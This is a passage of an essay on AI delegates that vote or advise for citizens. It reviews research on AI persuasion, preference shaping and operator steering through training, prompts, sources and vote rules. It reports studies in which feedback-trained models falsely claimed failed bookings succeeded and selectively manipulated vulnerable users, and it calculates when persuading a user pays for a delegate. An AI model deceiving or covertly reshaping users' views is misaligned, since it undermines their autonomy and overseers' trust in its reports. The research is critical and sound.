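*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) offers one way to tell good changes from bad. It defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. In rational persuasion, the persuader openly offers reasons or incentives, and the other person weighs them knowing that someone is trying to win her over. Coercion is also open, but it leaves her only one acceptable option. If a landlord threatened to evict the tenant unless she backed the housing plan, she could easily explain afterwards why she gave in. A manipulated person can't explain her decision in this way, because she doesn't know that someone else's purpose influenced it.

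Ordinary learning doesn't require an influencer. The tenant might walk past a finished six-storey block, find it less ugly than she feared, and change her mind. But learning and persuasion usually mix, because most of what people know about politics reaches them through somebody with an opinion. On this account, that is harmless as long as they can tell roughly who is speaking and why. Susser and colleagues give the example of graphic warnings on cigarette packets. These aren't manipulative even if smokers don't understand the psychology behind them, because smokers can guess that health officials want them to stop. They would be manipulative if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for them to turn smokers into drinkers.

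The definition requires intent, so it excludes an influence that stays hidden by accident. It doesn't require a falsehood, or that the person ends up worse off or decides differently than she otherwise would have. Proving that a particular person was manipulated is difficult because it takes evidence about the influencer's intentions and about what went on in the target's mind. Susser and colleagues suggest examining practices instead, by asking whether an operator conceals its influence, exploits people's weaknesses and targets them individually. Only the concealment is essential, but targeting makes a practice more worrying.

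### True facts, chosen by someone else

A delegate that never says anything false is a good test of this definition. Suppose the tenant asks her delegate about the housing bill. It tells her, correctly, that rents rose more slowly in two cities that allowed taller buildings, that most of the sites are car parks, and that the bill reserves some flats for people on low incomes. It leaves out that owners could also demolish occupied buildings, perhaps including hers. She decides to support the bill.

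Leaving things out can't be manipulation by itself, because every summary does it. If she asked for the best case in favour of the bill, she got what she asked for. If she can see on the delegate's first screen that a builders' association runs it, she can discount what she reads, as she would with a leaflet. But if she thinks she is reading a neutral briefing while the operator has instructed the delegate to promote the bill, the influence is hidden, and the operator has manipulated her using only true sentences. Susser and colleagues give a similar example. Your friends know that you worry about your weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, hoping to keep you from drinking that evening. They have manipulated you, even though the articles are accurate and you had already agreed that you shouldn't drink.

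A reasonable working test is whether the tenant would have treated the advice differently if she had known how the facts were chosen. The test doesn't measure how strong the influence is, since a delegate that openly favours the bill might sway her as much as one that favours it covertly.

The definition works less well when nobody chose which facts to present. Suppose users rate cheerful briefings more highly than gloomy ones, and the operator trains the delegate on those ratings until it stops mentioning demolition. Nobody intended to hide anything, so by this definition nobody has manipulated her, yet she supports the bill for the same defective reasons. Requiring intent seems right for assigning blame, but it is too narrow for identifying what to worry about. The broader term, preference shaping, covers both cases.

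### A target the system can move

The way an operator scores a system can lead the system to change people's preferences without the operator intending it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts what readers will click. The recommender can raise its score by making better predictions, as its designers intend, or by changing its readers so that they become easier to predict, which the designers don't want.

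They tested this in a simulated news service. Whenever the system showed a reader an article, the reader's interest in that topic grew, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. The researchers trained a simple neural network to predict clicks. They then repeated the training with selection added, running 20 copies side by side and regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, judged only on accuracy. Across 20 trials, selection made the system more accurate and made readers' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in systems that were more than 60% accurate. Below that, selection was associated with less drift than ordinary training.

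Krueger and colleagues' simulation shows that a common engineering choice can lead a system to exploit its influence over people while its official goal stays the same. It can't show how much real readers change, because the researchers built the drift into it. They also tried rotating systems between groups of users, so that no system would benefit from the users it had changed. This remedy worked in two very simple test problems but not in the news simulation.

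The same incentive can arise for a delegate whose operator scores it on how many of its owner's wishes it fulfils. Suppose the tenant has one request in each of ten rounds. She starts out wanting strict rent limits, which the city grants 40% of the time, but she could come to want modest help with moving costs instead, which the city grants 90% of the time. A delegate that always pursues rent limits scores 10 × 0.4 = 4 on average. Now suppose it spends the first round trying to persuade her to switch, and this works half the time. In each of the other nine rounds it fulfils her current wish with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65, so trying to change what she wants raises its average score to 9 × 0.65 = 5.85.

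In general, if there are $H$ rounds, the city grants A with probability $a$ and B with probability $b$, and persuasion succeeds with probability $p$, persuading first pays when

$$(H-1)\,[\,a+p(b-a)\,] > Ha$$

With these numbers, persuasion needs to succeed only about 9% of the time to be worthwhile over ten rounds. Other assumptions matter more:

| Version of the example | Always serving A | Persuading first |
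|---|---|---|
| As described | 4.00 | 5.85 |
| Persuasion succeeds one time in ten | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Only two rounds | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Only three rounds | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| Her new wish lasts one round, then she returns to A | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Her new wish lasts two rounds, then she returns to A | 4.00 | 4.10 |
| The score counts only her original wish, A | 4.00 | 3.60 at most |

The example also assumes that persuading her loses the system at most one round's score, that the score includes no penalty for changing her mind, and that training lets the system learn that persuasion raises its total score. Under these assumptions, training that favours high-scoring behaviour is enough to produce persuasion, even if the system has no aims of its own.

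The table's last row suggests an obvious fix, which is to score the delegate on what its owner wanted at the start. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine that fix and seven other ways of scoring a system when people's preferences can change. They write $\theta_t$ for a person's state of mind at time $t$, including her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences, and $R_{\theta_t}$ for how she would then rate what the system does. Scoring a system on her current wishes over $H$ rounds means maximising

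$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ the system's action. Nothing in the sum stops the system from increasing it by changing $\theta_t$. In their example, a man called Bob would rate his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100. Once he believes them, he rates each further exposure at +100, so over more than two rounds the highest-scoring system always converts him.

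Replacing $\theta_t$ with Bob's original state of mind, $\theta_0$, protects him if he starts out sceptical. But if he already believes the conspiracy theories when scoring begins, the system scores best by keeping him that way, and by pulling him back if he starts to have doubts. The tenant's delegate would likewise keep pursuing rent limits after she had read the research and changed her mind. Scoring on her final wishes is worse, because it ignores her earlier objections. Looking only one step ahead removes the incentive for slow campaigns but not for quick tricks such as clickbait.

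Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule under which the system acts only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would be at least as satisfied as if the system did nothing. In Bob's case, the only option that satisfies this rule is to do nothing. They conclude that all eight methods either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. For delegates, this means that designers must still decide which changes of mind are legitimate, whatever formula they use.

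### What models learned from user feedback

Language models resemble real delegates more closely than Krueger's news recommender does. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. The model talked with simulated users, played by other language models, who gave each conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers repeatedly trained the model towards conversations that users liked and away from those they disliked.

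Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, users asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool failed without showing them the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This resembles the ten-round example, because a model that can't fulfil a wish does better if the user drops it.

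In another setting, users asked political questions that revealed their own views, and the model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme ones. These were single exchanges, and the reported result doesn't show that anyone's opinion changed. Still, a delegate that endorses a citizen's every passing opinion could plausibly strengthen those opinions.

In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in users whose background suggested that they were gullible or overdependent, while giving sensible advice to everyone else. It did so even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. At that rate, an auditor who interviewed 50 users at random would have about a 36% chance of meeting no vulnerable users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect that the models had become worse after training. Mixing safety examples into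 the training reduced the harm only slightly but improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

Williams and colleagues designed some of these users to reward bad answers, and they acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on approval can produce manipulation, but it does not reliably show how often commercial systems manipulate people. They defend its realism mainly by arguing that even a small share of such users is enough to produce manipulation, and an operator might not notice it because so few users are affected.

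### How far a conversation moves opinion

Experiments with people mostly test deliberate persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models. Each model had instructions to persuade the participant to take a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no such conversation.

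A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points relative to the control group, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1. These are average movements along a scale, so a ten-point effect doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. Conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, which is still a large effect for a single conversation.

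Arguments personalised to the participant were on average only 0.43 points more persuasive than general ones, and no method of personalisation added more than a point. This is mildly reassuring, because a delegate's special advantage is the information it has about its owner. But the models had at most a participant's starting opinion, a short explanation of it and nine background facts, far less than a delegate could gather over several years.

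Claims that sounded factual made much more difference. Models told to provide information shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. With the information prompt, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Prompting or training that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Nobody can check 25 claims in nine minutes, so even though the exchange looks like rational persuasion, with the model offering reasons and the listener weighing them, the listener's judgment depends largely on trust.

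Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. In one method, a second model predicted how much each possible reply would change the listener's opinion. The system generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about six points to nine, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o, so an operator wouldn't need one of the largest models to attempt this kind of persuasion.

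In the first study in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg's group later compared AI with ordinary people recruited online, top performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. Both sides argued in text, so the result may not apply to doorstep canvassing, where voice and presence also matter.

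Effects on candidate choice vary more between countries. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for a leading candidate in three national elections. Among roughly 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about ten points. Americans had probably heard most of the arguments about Trump already, so a chatbot would have had less new information to give them.

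People who ask a delegate for help aren't expecting an argument, so a smaller experiment with covertly partisan assistants may be more relevant. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher, Feng and colleagues asked 299 Americans to form opinions on little-known political issues and to divide a city's budget, with help from a chatbot. The researchers had instructed some chatbots to lean liberal or conservative. Participants tended to move towards the chatbot's position, even when it conflicted with their party's. People who knew more about AI were somewhat less affected. The sample was small, and the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, so the study doesn't show how long the change lasts. But participants were using AI to complete a task, on questions they hadn't thought much about, much as citizens would use delegates.

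### Defending views one never held

A delegate can also influence its owner without arguing for anything, by telling her what she thinks. Habermolt's agents keep a written profile of each user, and any delegate that explains its votes will make statements such as "You have generally favoured new housing." Experiments on choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has switched their choice, suggest that she often won't notice if the profile is wrong.

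Lars Hall, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues tested this during Sweden's 2010 general election campaign, as described in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013). They asked people how they intended to vote and had them fill in a survey on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. The experimenters then used sleight of hand to alter some answers so that the form placed each person in the opposite camp. They asked participants to explain the altered answers, added up the scores and asked them again how they intended to vote.

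Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted the false overall score as their own. Many argued for positions they had rejected a few minutes earlier. By the end, 48% were open to voting for either coalition, compared with at most 10% of voters in opinion polls. The 48% includes people who were undecided before the experimenters altered anything, so it doesn't measure how many people the alterations moved.

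A later study by Strandberg and colleagues, *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), examined whether the changes last. It included two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants. In the first, people corrected only about half of the altered answers, and the second showed the same pattern. Their attitudes moved towards the false answers, and the shift was still present a week later. It was considerably larger among people whom the researchers had asked to give arguments for the altered answer, so defending a position seems to account for much of the change. People with stronger analytical skills corrected more answers, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

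A delegate that asks its owner to elaborate on her supposed view would invite her to do the same thing. Some Habermolt users may also have read an inaccurate opinion and accepted it as their own, which would be another reason so few revised their agents' opinions.

Misreporting can turn into preference shaping when a citizen adopts her delegate's errors. Suppose a delegate predicts its owner's views on 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. She reviews its answers, corrects ten of the mistakes and comes to believe the other ten. At the next audit, the delegate's measured error has fallen from 20% to zero, but half of that improvement came from her views changing to match its answers. Even though real people wouldn't adopt errors this completely, comparing votes with current opinions can't show whether a delegate learned a citizen's views or changed them.

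### Is this different from ordinary politics?

Outside influences shape everyone's political preferences. The tenant may have learned her suspicion of developers from her father and taken her views on rent from a union newsletter. Neither source was neutral, but nobody thinks her vote therefore belongs to her father or the union. If outside influence disqualified a preference, no citizen would have any political will to represent.

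Susser and colleagues accept that social circumstances shape every choice. They consider a person autonomous if she can endorse her decision for reasons of her own, wherever those reasons came from. They distinguish online manipulation from general social conditioning because it uses information about individuals to target them, and because it is usually easy to identify who benefits. These criteria work well for a party that secretly instructs its delegates, but less well when training on ratings has led a delegate to withhold bad news from everyone, since that delegate doesn't target anyone and it may be unclear who benefits.

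Carroll and colleagues propose measuring influence without relying on anyone's intentions. They compare how a person's preferences develop when the system is in use with how they would have developed if it had done nothing. A city could approximate this by giving delegates to a random half of volunteers and surveying everyone a year later. Any systematic difference between the two groups would show how much the delegates had influenced people. That influence wouldn't necessarily be bad, since a delegate that explained the housing bill well would also change people's minds.

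Sceptics about persuasion make a different objection, that the effects measured in experiments mostly disappear in real campaigns, and there is good evidence for this. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 49 field experiments on contact such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. Their best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate was zero. A method can also be manipulative without being effective. The firm Cambridge Analytica boasted of exploiting voters' psychological weaknesses. Susser and colleagues consider its practices manipulative but say that how well they worked remains a mystery.

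The participants in the AI experiments were also paid for their attention. Outside the laboratory, people hang up or close the window, and friends and rival campaigns argue the other side. These differences suggest that an 11.8-point shift in a survey is not a reliable forecast of an election result.

Several features of delegates weaken the comparison with campaigns, however. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade voters in primaries and ballot measure contests, where party labels offer no guidance. People would most like a delegate's help with these kinds of questions. A delegate also does not have to compete for its owner's attention as a canvasser does, because the owner starts the conversation. That conversation is private, so opponents cannot see and answer a delegate's misleading claims as they can those in a leaflet.

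Repeated persuasion also costs less when an AI system does it. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI system doesn't tire, so it can talk for as long as the other person is willing and return to a subject as often as works best. It can also adjust its approach using what it has learned from everyone else. A campaign might pay for one conversation with the tenant, but her delegate could have one with her every month.

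Suppose each monthly conversation with a delegate moves a citizen's opinion ten points in the same direction, and 40% of any accumulated shift remains by the next conversation. The total shift would settle at about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 points just before the next. On these assumptions, repetition maintains a change that would otherwise fade, but the change doesn't keep growing. The calculation also assumes that she never gets bored of the argument, which no long experiment on political conversations with delegates has tested.

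Dependence is the least tested part of the reply. Giovanola (2026), in *AI and Democratic Citizenship*, argues that personalised persuasion works best on people who have already begun to hand their judgement to automated systems. The policy paper makes a related point, citing research on automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine even when other evidence should make them doubt it. It also argues that politically sophisticated citizens are better able to resist manipulation. The Swedish results give some reason to question that, since people who were more involved in politics weren't better at spotting altered answers. Politically engaged citizens who trust their delegate may therefore be no safer than others.

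On this evidence, a delegate could probably change its owner's views on unfamiliar questions, but it would be much less likely to change a committed partisan's mind. Influence over unfamiliar questions would still matter a good deal, because they make up most of what a legislature decides.

### When citizens stop forming views

A delegate could weaken its owner's political judgement even if it never pushed her in any direction. Schneier and Sanders write in AI Frontiers that people's capacity for democracy could weaken if they let delegates debate issues and then report the result. They draw on Aristotle's idea that people fulfil themselves by taking part in politics. They treat this loss differently from forgetting how to drive, which they suggest people might accept, just as most have forgotten how to handle a horse and buggy. On their view, a country might pass better laws with the help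 of delegates and still be worse off in the long run.

They also worry that people who believe an AI's account of their preferences could lose their sense of personal conviction, and that the resulting feedback could push people towards extreme views or entrench the parties. The choice-blindness experiments make it more credible that people would believe such an account, because they show people adopting a false account of their own views. The experiments don't show that the process continues or that views become more extreme. A delegate that kept describing its owner as a moderate might equally make her more moderate.

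Evidence on the loss of judgement itself is indirect. In the budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues, sending an agent changed people's policy views less than taking part did, so delegating does seem to remove an occasion for rethinking. But most citizens probably wouldn't have debated most legislation anyway. The tenant would probably never have heard of the zoning bill, so using a delegate wouldn't make her study such bills any less. A delegate that told her about the bill could leave her with more opinions than before.

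The risk is greater for questions the citizen now thinks about herself. If her delegate handles these too, it will have to rely more and more on her old opinions or its own guesses. Checking with her more often would give her more practice in making up her mind, but it would also give the delegate more chances to influence what she decides.

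## How operators can steer the system

An operator can steer the outcome without changing anyone's mind. It can alter the model's training, the system prompt, the sources the model may consult, the wording and order of the questions, the threshold for asking the citizen, or the rule that combines the votes. Tampering with the training, the prompt or the sources usually produces misreporting. The questions, the threshold and the counting rule can decide a result even when every delegate votes as its owner would have.

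### Training and fine-tuning

A developer can hurt a party by training a model on very little text about it, and may not know it has done so. Before the municipal elections of March 2026, the Dutch data protection authority asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral for voting advice. Security.NL's *AP adviseert opnieuw om AI-chatbots niet te gebruiken voor stemadvies* reports that the chatbots declined to advise in only 7% of requests. When they named a first choice, it was a local party in 1% of cases, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Chatbots die stemadvies geven, negeren lokale partijen, klaagt AP*. Local parties had won 36% of the vote at the previous elections. The authority's tentative explanation is that local parties appear less often in training data, and that information about them is often thinner or older. The correct share for the test depends on the views the testers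 typed in, so it need not be 36%, but it is hard to imagine a sensible set of views for which it would be 1%.

The authority had found a different distortion before the parliamentary election of October 2025. It compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established websites that match voters' answers to parties' positions. The far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came first in more than 56% of cases, and for one chatbot in more than 80%, according to its press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. The centre-right CDA almost never came first, even when the user's input matched its positions exactly, so a delegate that chose parties this way would misrepresent nearly every CDA voter.

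Individual users were unlikely to notice, because each saw one plausible recommendation. Detecting such a bias takes many profiles, especially if it is subtle. If a retrained model raised a party's share of recommendations from 20% to 22%, a tester would need roughly 6,500 answers from before the change and as many from after it to detect the difference reliably. The operator may not know about the bias either, since it often buys the model from another company. Developers can also train models to pursue objectives that users do not see.

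### The system prompt

Retraining a model takes time and money, but an operator can edit its system prompt in a minute and change it back the day after the vote. The best-documented cases of such edits involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. The next day xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to monitor the answers around the clock.

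Erikson treats Grok as the extreme case of a chatbot whose owner might use it to promote certain views. In June Musk called one of Grok's answers about political violence a "major fail" and wrote that he was working on it. In early July xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt instructing it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologized four days later. It blamed a code update that had fed Grok outdated instructions for 16 hours, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and said the underlying model hadn't changed.

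That month, users of the newer Grok 4 noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on a contested subject. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions of its own, but that because xAI had built it, it should look for what the company or Musk had said. By that account, nobody had told it to defer to Musk. This is a problem for delegates too. The tenant's delegate has no record of her views on building heights, and it might look to the operator's opinion for an answer.

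This evidence rests partly on xAI's account of its own mistakes. The cases also involve a chatbot speaking for itself, although the same instructions in a delegate's prompt would have made it misreport its owner's views. Users noticed the changes in May and July because the results were grotesque. An instruction to give slightly more weight to "neighbourhood character" in housing bills would not have produced anything that stood out. Publishing the prompt helps if it includes everything the model receives, but in July some of the instructions came from separate code.

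### The sources a model may consult

An operator can also restrict what a model reads without dictating its conclusion. In February 2025, users who got Grok to reveal its prompt found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction, and Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it without asking anyone.

Even a tool that its makers present as neutral depends on its operators' choices of sources. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) describes Wahl.Chat, which promised German voters neutral answers based on the parties' manifestos. The system looked up relevant passages and gave them to a GPT-4 model along with the question. A manifesto is a party's account of itself, so answers based on manifestos tend to leave out broken promises. Wahl.Chat also drew current information from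 Perplexity, an AI search service, so a second company influenced what the model read.

*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind, run in the last week before Japan's lower-house election of 8 February 2026. Miyazaki and Hall sent 36,300 prompts to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each prompt gave a fictional voter's sex and region and, except in a control group, the voter's opinion on the issue that mattered most to them. The model had to search the web and name one of eleven parties.

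The stated opinion could change a party's chance of being recommended by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details changed it by at most 7. Opposing changes to Japan's pacifist constitution raised the Communist Party's chance by 37 to 98 points, depending on the model. But on every issue where the Communists took a left-leaning position, at least one other party took the same position. Because the prompt gave only one opinion and asked for only one party, the model often had to choose among several parties that matched equally well. If the Communists were one of three matching parties, a random choice would have selected them a third of the time.

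The pattern is less uniform than the title suggests. Wanting to remove the sales tax on food barely affected the Communists' chances, even though the party favoured a permanent cut or abolition. Wanting better relations with China raised their chances by 60 points in GPT-5 Mini and 42 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the party had answered "neither" when a newspaper asked whether it favoured closer ties. Two other parties had said yes, so the models were not simply choosing among parties that matched this preference equally well.

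Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern mainly to which sources models can access. The Communist Party publishes its newspaper, *Akahata*, on a free website that looks like any other news site, while major Japanese newspapers have set up technical barriers to AI crawlers for copyright reasons. When the researchers asked models to sort 30 websites into journalism and public relations, the models labelled some party pages as journalism. Hall's essay *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026) adds that developers have made models so wary of seeming biased that they often repeat political claims without evaluating them, which would make a skewed set of sources matter more.

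But the evidence for this explanation is mixed. Grok cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, so the barriers evidently weren't complete, yet it still showed some of the strongest shifts towards the Communists. When Miyazaki and Hall repeated the test in March without web search, the effect weakened substantially in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but persisted in GPT-4o Mini and Grok. In the newer GPT-5.4, a left-leaning opinion raised Communist recommendations by 56 points with search and 60 without. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that the sources models can access drive the results. The party's pages may also have influenced the models during training, and this experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of search.

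Running Grok with and without access to posts on X was a cleaner test of a small change in sources. No party's share moved by more than two points, but an operator could decide a close vote with a change of that size, and few people would notice. Whether users can inspect the sources depends on the model. GPT-5 Mini included links in 92.2% of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash included them in 0.1%.

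### The questions and their order

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) told Gemini to pick a party for each survey respondent in Germany's 2025 election, based on their positions on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate change against economic growth. Respondents also rated how important each of these three issues was to them, but they had no way to say that they cared most about something else, such as rents. The tax question presented better services as requiring higher taxes, so a voter who would rather borrow had no obvious answer. The researchers had no stake in the outcome, but an operator who did could control the agenda by choosing three issues on which its favoured party is popular. Each recommendation would still follow accurately from the voter's answers. A voter might notice that a topic is missing, but probably not which party its absence helps.

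The order of votes can be just as powerful. Suppose 300 citizens are choosing among three options for new housing, and their delegates know exactly how each citizen ranks them.

| Citizens | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 who want as many homes as possible | Six storeys near stations | Four storeys citywide | Current limits |
| 100 who dislike tall buildings | Four storeys citywide | Current limits | Six storeys near stations |
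| 100 who want their own streets left alone | Current limits | Six storeys near stations | Four storeys citywide |

Six storeys near stations beats four storeys citywide by 200 votes to 100. Four storeys citywide beats the current limits by 200 to 100, and the current limits beat six storeys near stations by the same margin. Whichever option the city adopts, two thirds of its citizens would prefer a different one. Political scientists call this a voting cycle. If the operator holds two votes, with the winner of the first going on to face the remaining option, the order decides everything:

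| First vote | Winner | Second vote against | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six storeys near stations or four storeys citywide | Six storeys near stations | Current limits | Current limits |
| Four storeys citywide or current limits | Four storeys citywide | Six storeys near stations | Six storeys near stations |
| Current limits or six storeys near stations | Current limits | Four storeys citywide | Four storeys citywide |

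The option left out of the first vote always wins. An auditor would find that all 300 delegates voted faithfully both times. If the delegates voted tactically, with the final round in mind, the order that favours each option would change, but the operator could still get any result it wanted.

Cycles are probably uncommon. If every ranking were equally likely, three options would produce one about 9% of the time in a large electorate, and real opinions tend to be more orderly. Committee chairs have long had this power too, but they have to guess how members will vote. An operator with a prediction for every citizen can calculate the result of each voting order in advance, and can check whether adding a fourth option would create a cycle. Citizens could detect this only if they saw the full rankings. Habermolt isn't vulnerable to this manipulation, because its voting rule compares all the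 statements at once.

### When the system asks the citizen

The operator can set a different threshold for consulting a delegate's owner depending on how the delegate would vote. Suppose delegates correctly predict that 450 of 1,000 citizens support a housing bill and 550 oppose it. The operator lets delegates cast yes votes automatically but requires citizens to confirm no votes, perhaps arguing that blocking new homes is a serious step. If 60% of the opponents respond in time, the bill passes 450 to 330. Every vote cast is accurate, so this is agenda control rather than misreporting. An opponent asked to confirm her vote would probably think her delegate was being careful. Only someone with a record of whom the system asked, and about what, could see the pattern.

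Such differences can also arise by accident. In the Japanese test, GPT-5 Mini declined to name a party for 21.1% of voters with right-leaning opinions and 16.4% of those with left-leaning ones. For voters who wanted to limit foreign workers, it declined 37.9% of the time. If a delegate passed those questions back to its owner and many owners never answered, this group would lose votes even though nobody had intended it. When given no opinion, GPT-5 Mini declined in 55.3% of cases and Grok never did, so the choice of model also determines how readily a delegate declines.

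### The rule that combines the votes

Even if no ballot changes, the operator can influence the result by choosing how to count the votes. *Generative AI voting* includes test prompts that list Swiss neighbourhood projects competing for a budget of 50,000 francs, including a park (30,000), a mental health project (15,000) and activities for older people (10,000). Suppose 100 residents vote on these three. Sixty approve the park, 55 of those 60 also approve the activities, and the other 40 residents approve only the mental health project.

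Funding projects in order of popularity pays for the park and the activities but leaves too little for mental health. Under one version of equal shares, each resident controls 500 francs, and projects are considered in the same order, but each goes ahead only if its supporters can pay for it. The park's 60 supporters spend all their money on it, and the other 40 residents have 20,000 francs, enough for the mental health project. People can reasonably defend either rule, but an operator that can predict the ballots could work out both results before announcing which rule applies. Choosing the rule this way doesn't misreport anyone's vote. It is closer to agenda control, although the question put to voters stays the same. This power is also the easiest to check, because anyone with the anonymous ballots and the published rule can repeat the count.

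### Telling steering from accident

According to TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*, the Dutch authority stressed that the chatbots it tested in 2025 were not deliberately biased. Nothing in the Japanese results suggests intent either. Newspapers blocked crawlers to protect their copyright, a party put its newspaper online to win readers, and AI companies added web search to keep answers current. These decisions could help produce more Communist recommendations without anyone intending it.

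An investigator can rarely tell from the outputs alone whether someone meant to produce a bias, though its timing can help. In a seven-day test in Japan, the models' recommendations stayed broadly stable, which is consistent with a lasting property of the models. A sudden change in recommendations on the day someone edited a prompt would be much more suspicious. The investigator also needs the operator's records of who changed what and why.

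An operator that discovers an accidental bias and keeps it because it likes the results is also steering the system from then on. It could even choose a model for its existing bias. When the fictional Japanese voters gave no opinion, Grok with ordinary web search recommended the ruling Liberal Democrats 49.8% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to choose in 66% of cases. An operator that wanted undecided citizens to lean towards the government could pick Grok, without writing any biased instructions.

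### Governments as operators and customers

A government that runs its own delegates or mediator can use every point of control described above. Governments can also pressure companies that run these systems, as the United States does partly through what it buys. In January 2025 the White House called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". An executive order that July, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order allows developers to build in partisan judgements if the user asks for them or can readily see them, so a delegate that openly argues for its owner's views would seem acceptable.

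The problem is that the president gets to define neutrality. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should avoid, and another president could name something else. The order covers only what the government buys, but a company may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everybody than to maintain a separate version for officials. A citizen whose delegate ran on that model could not tell that a procurement rule had affected it.

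China regulates the output of models offered to its public. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and ban output that incites people to subvert state power. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment. A 2024 technical standard requires providers to keep one bank of questions that the model should refuse, with a refusal rate of at least 95%, and another on subjects such as China's political system that it should answer, with a refusal rate of no more than 5%. A delegate under these rules could not speak for a citizen who wanted competitive national elections. Whether it refused or changed the subject, it would misreport her views while its operator complied with the law.

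The Dutch government has taken nearly the opposite position. In written answers published as Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026), the interior minister said the state had stayed out of voting aids because it must remain neutral in election debates. He also acknowledged that no Dutch body could act against an unreliable AI voting aid. This approach leaves control of voting aids entirely to private operators.

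### Whether reputation is enough

A common reply is that companies don't need such supervision, because users would soon abandon a delegate that betrayed them. Some evidence supports this. xAI reversed its worst changes within days and began publishing its prompts. Before the Dutch municipal elections, some AI voting aids recommended parties that weren't standing. After complaints about errors in these aids, the creator of keus.nl, a voting aid built on Claude, took it offline before the vote. OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly committed to political neutrality.

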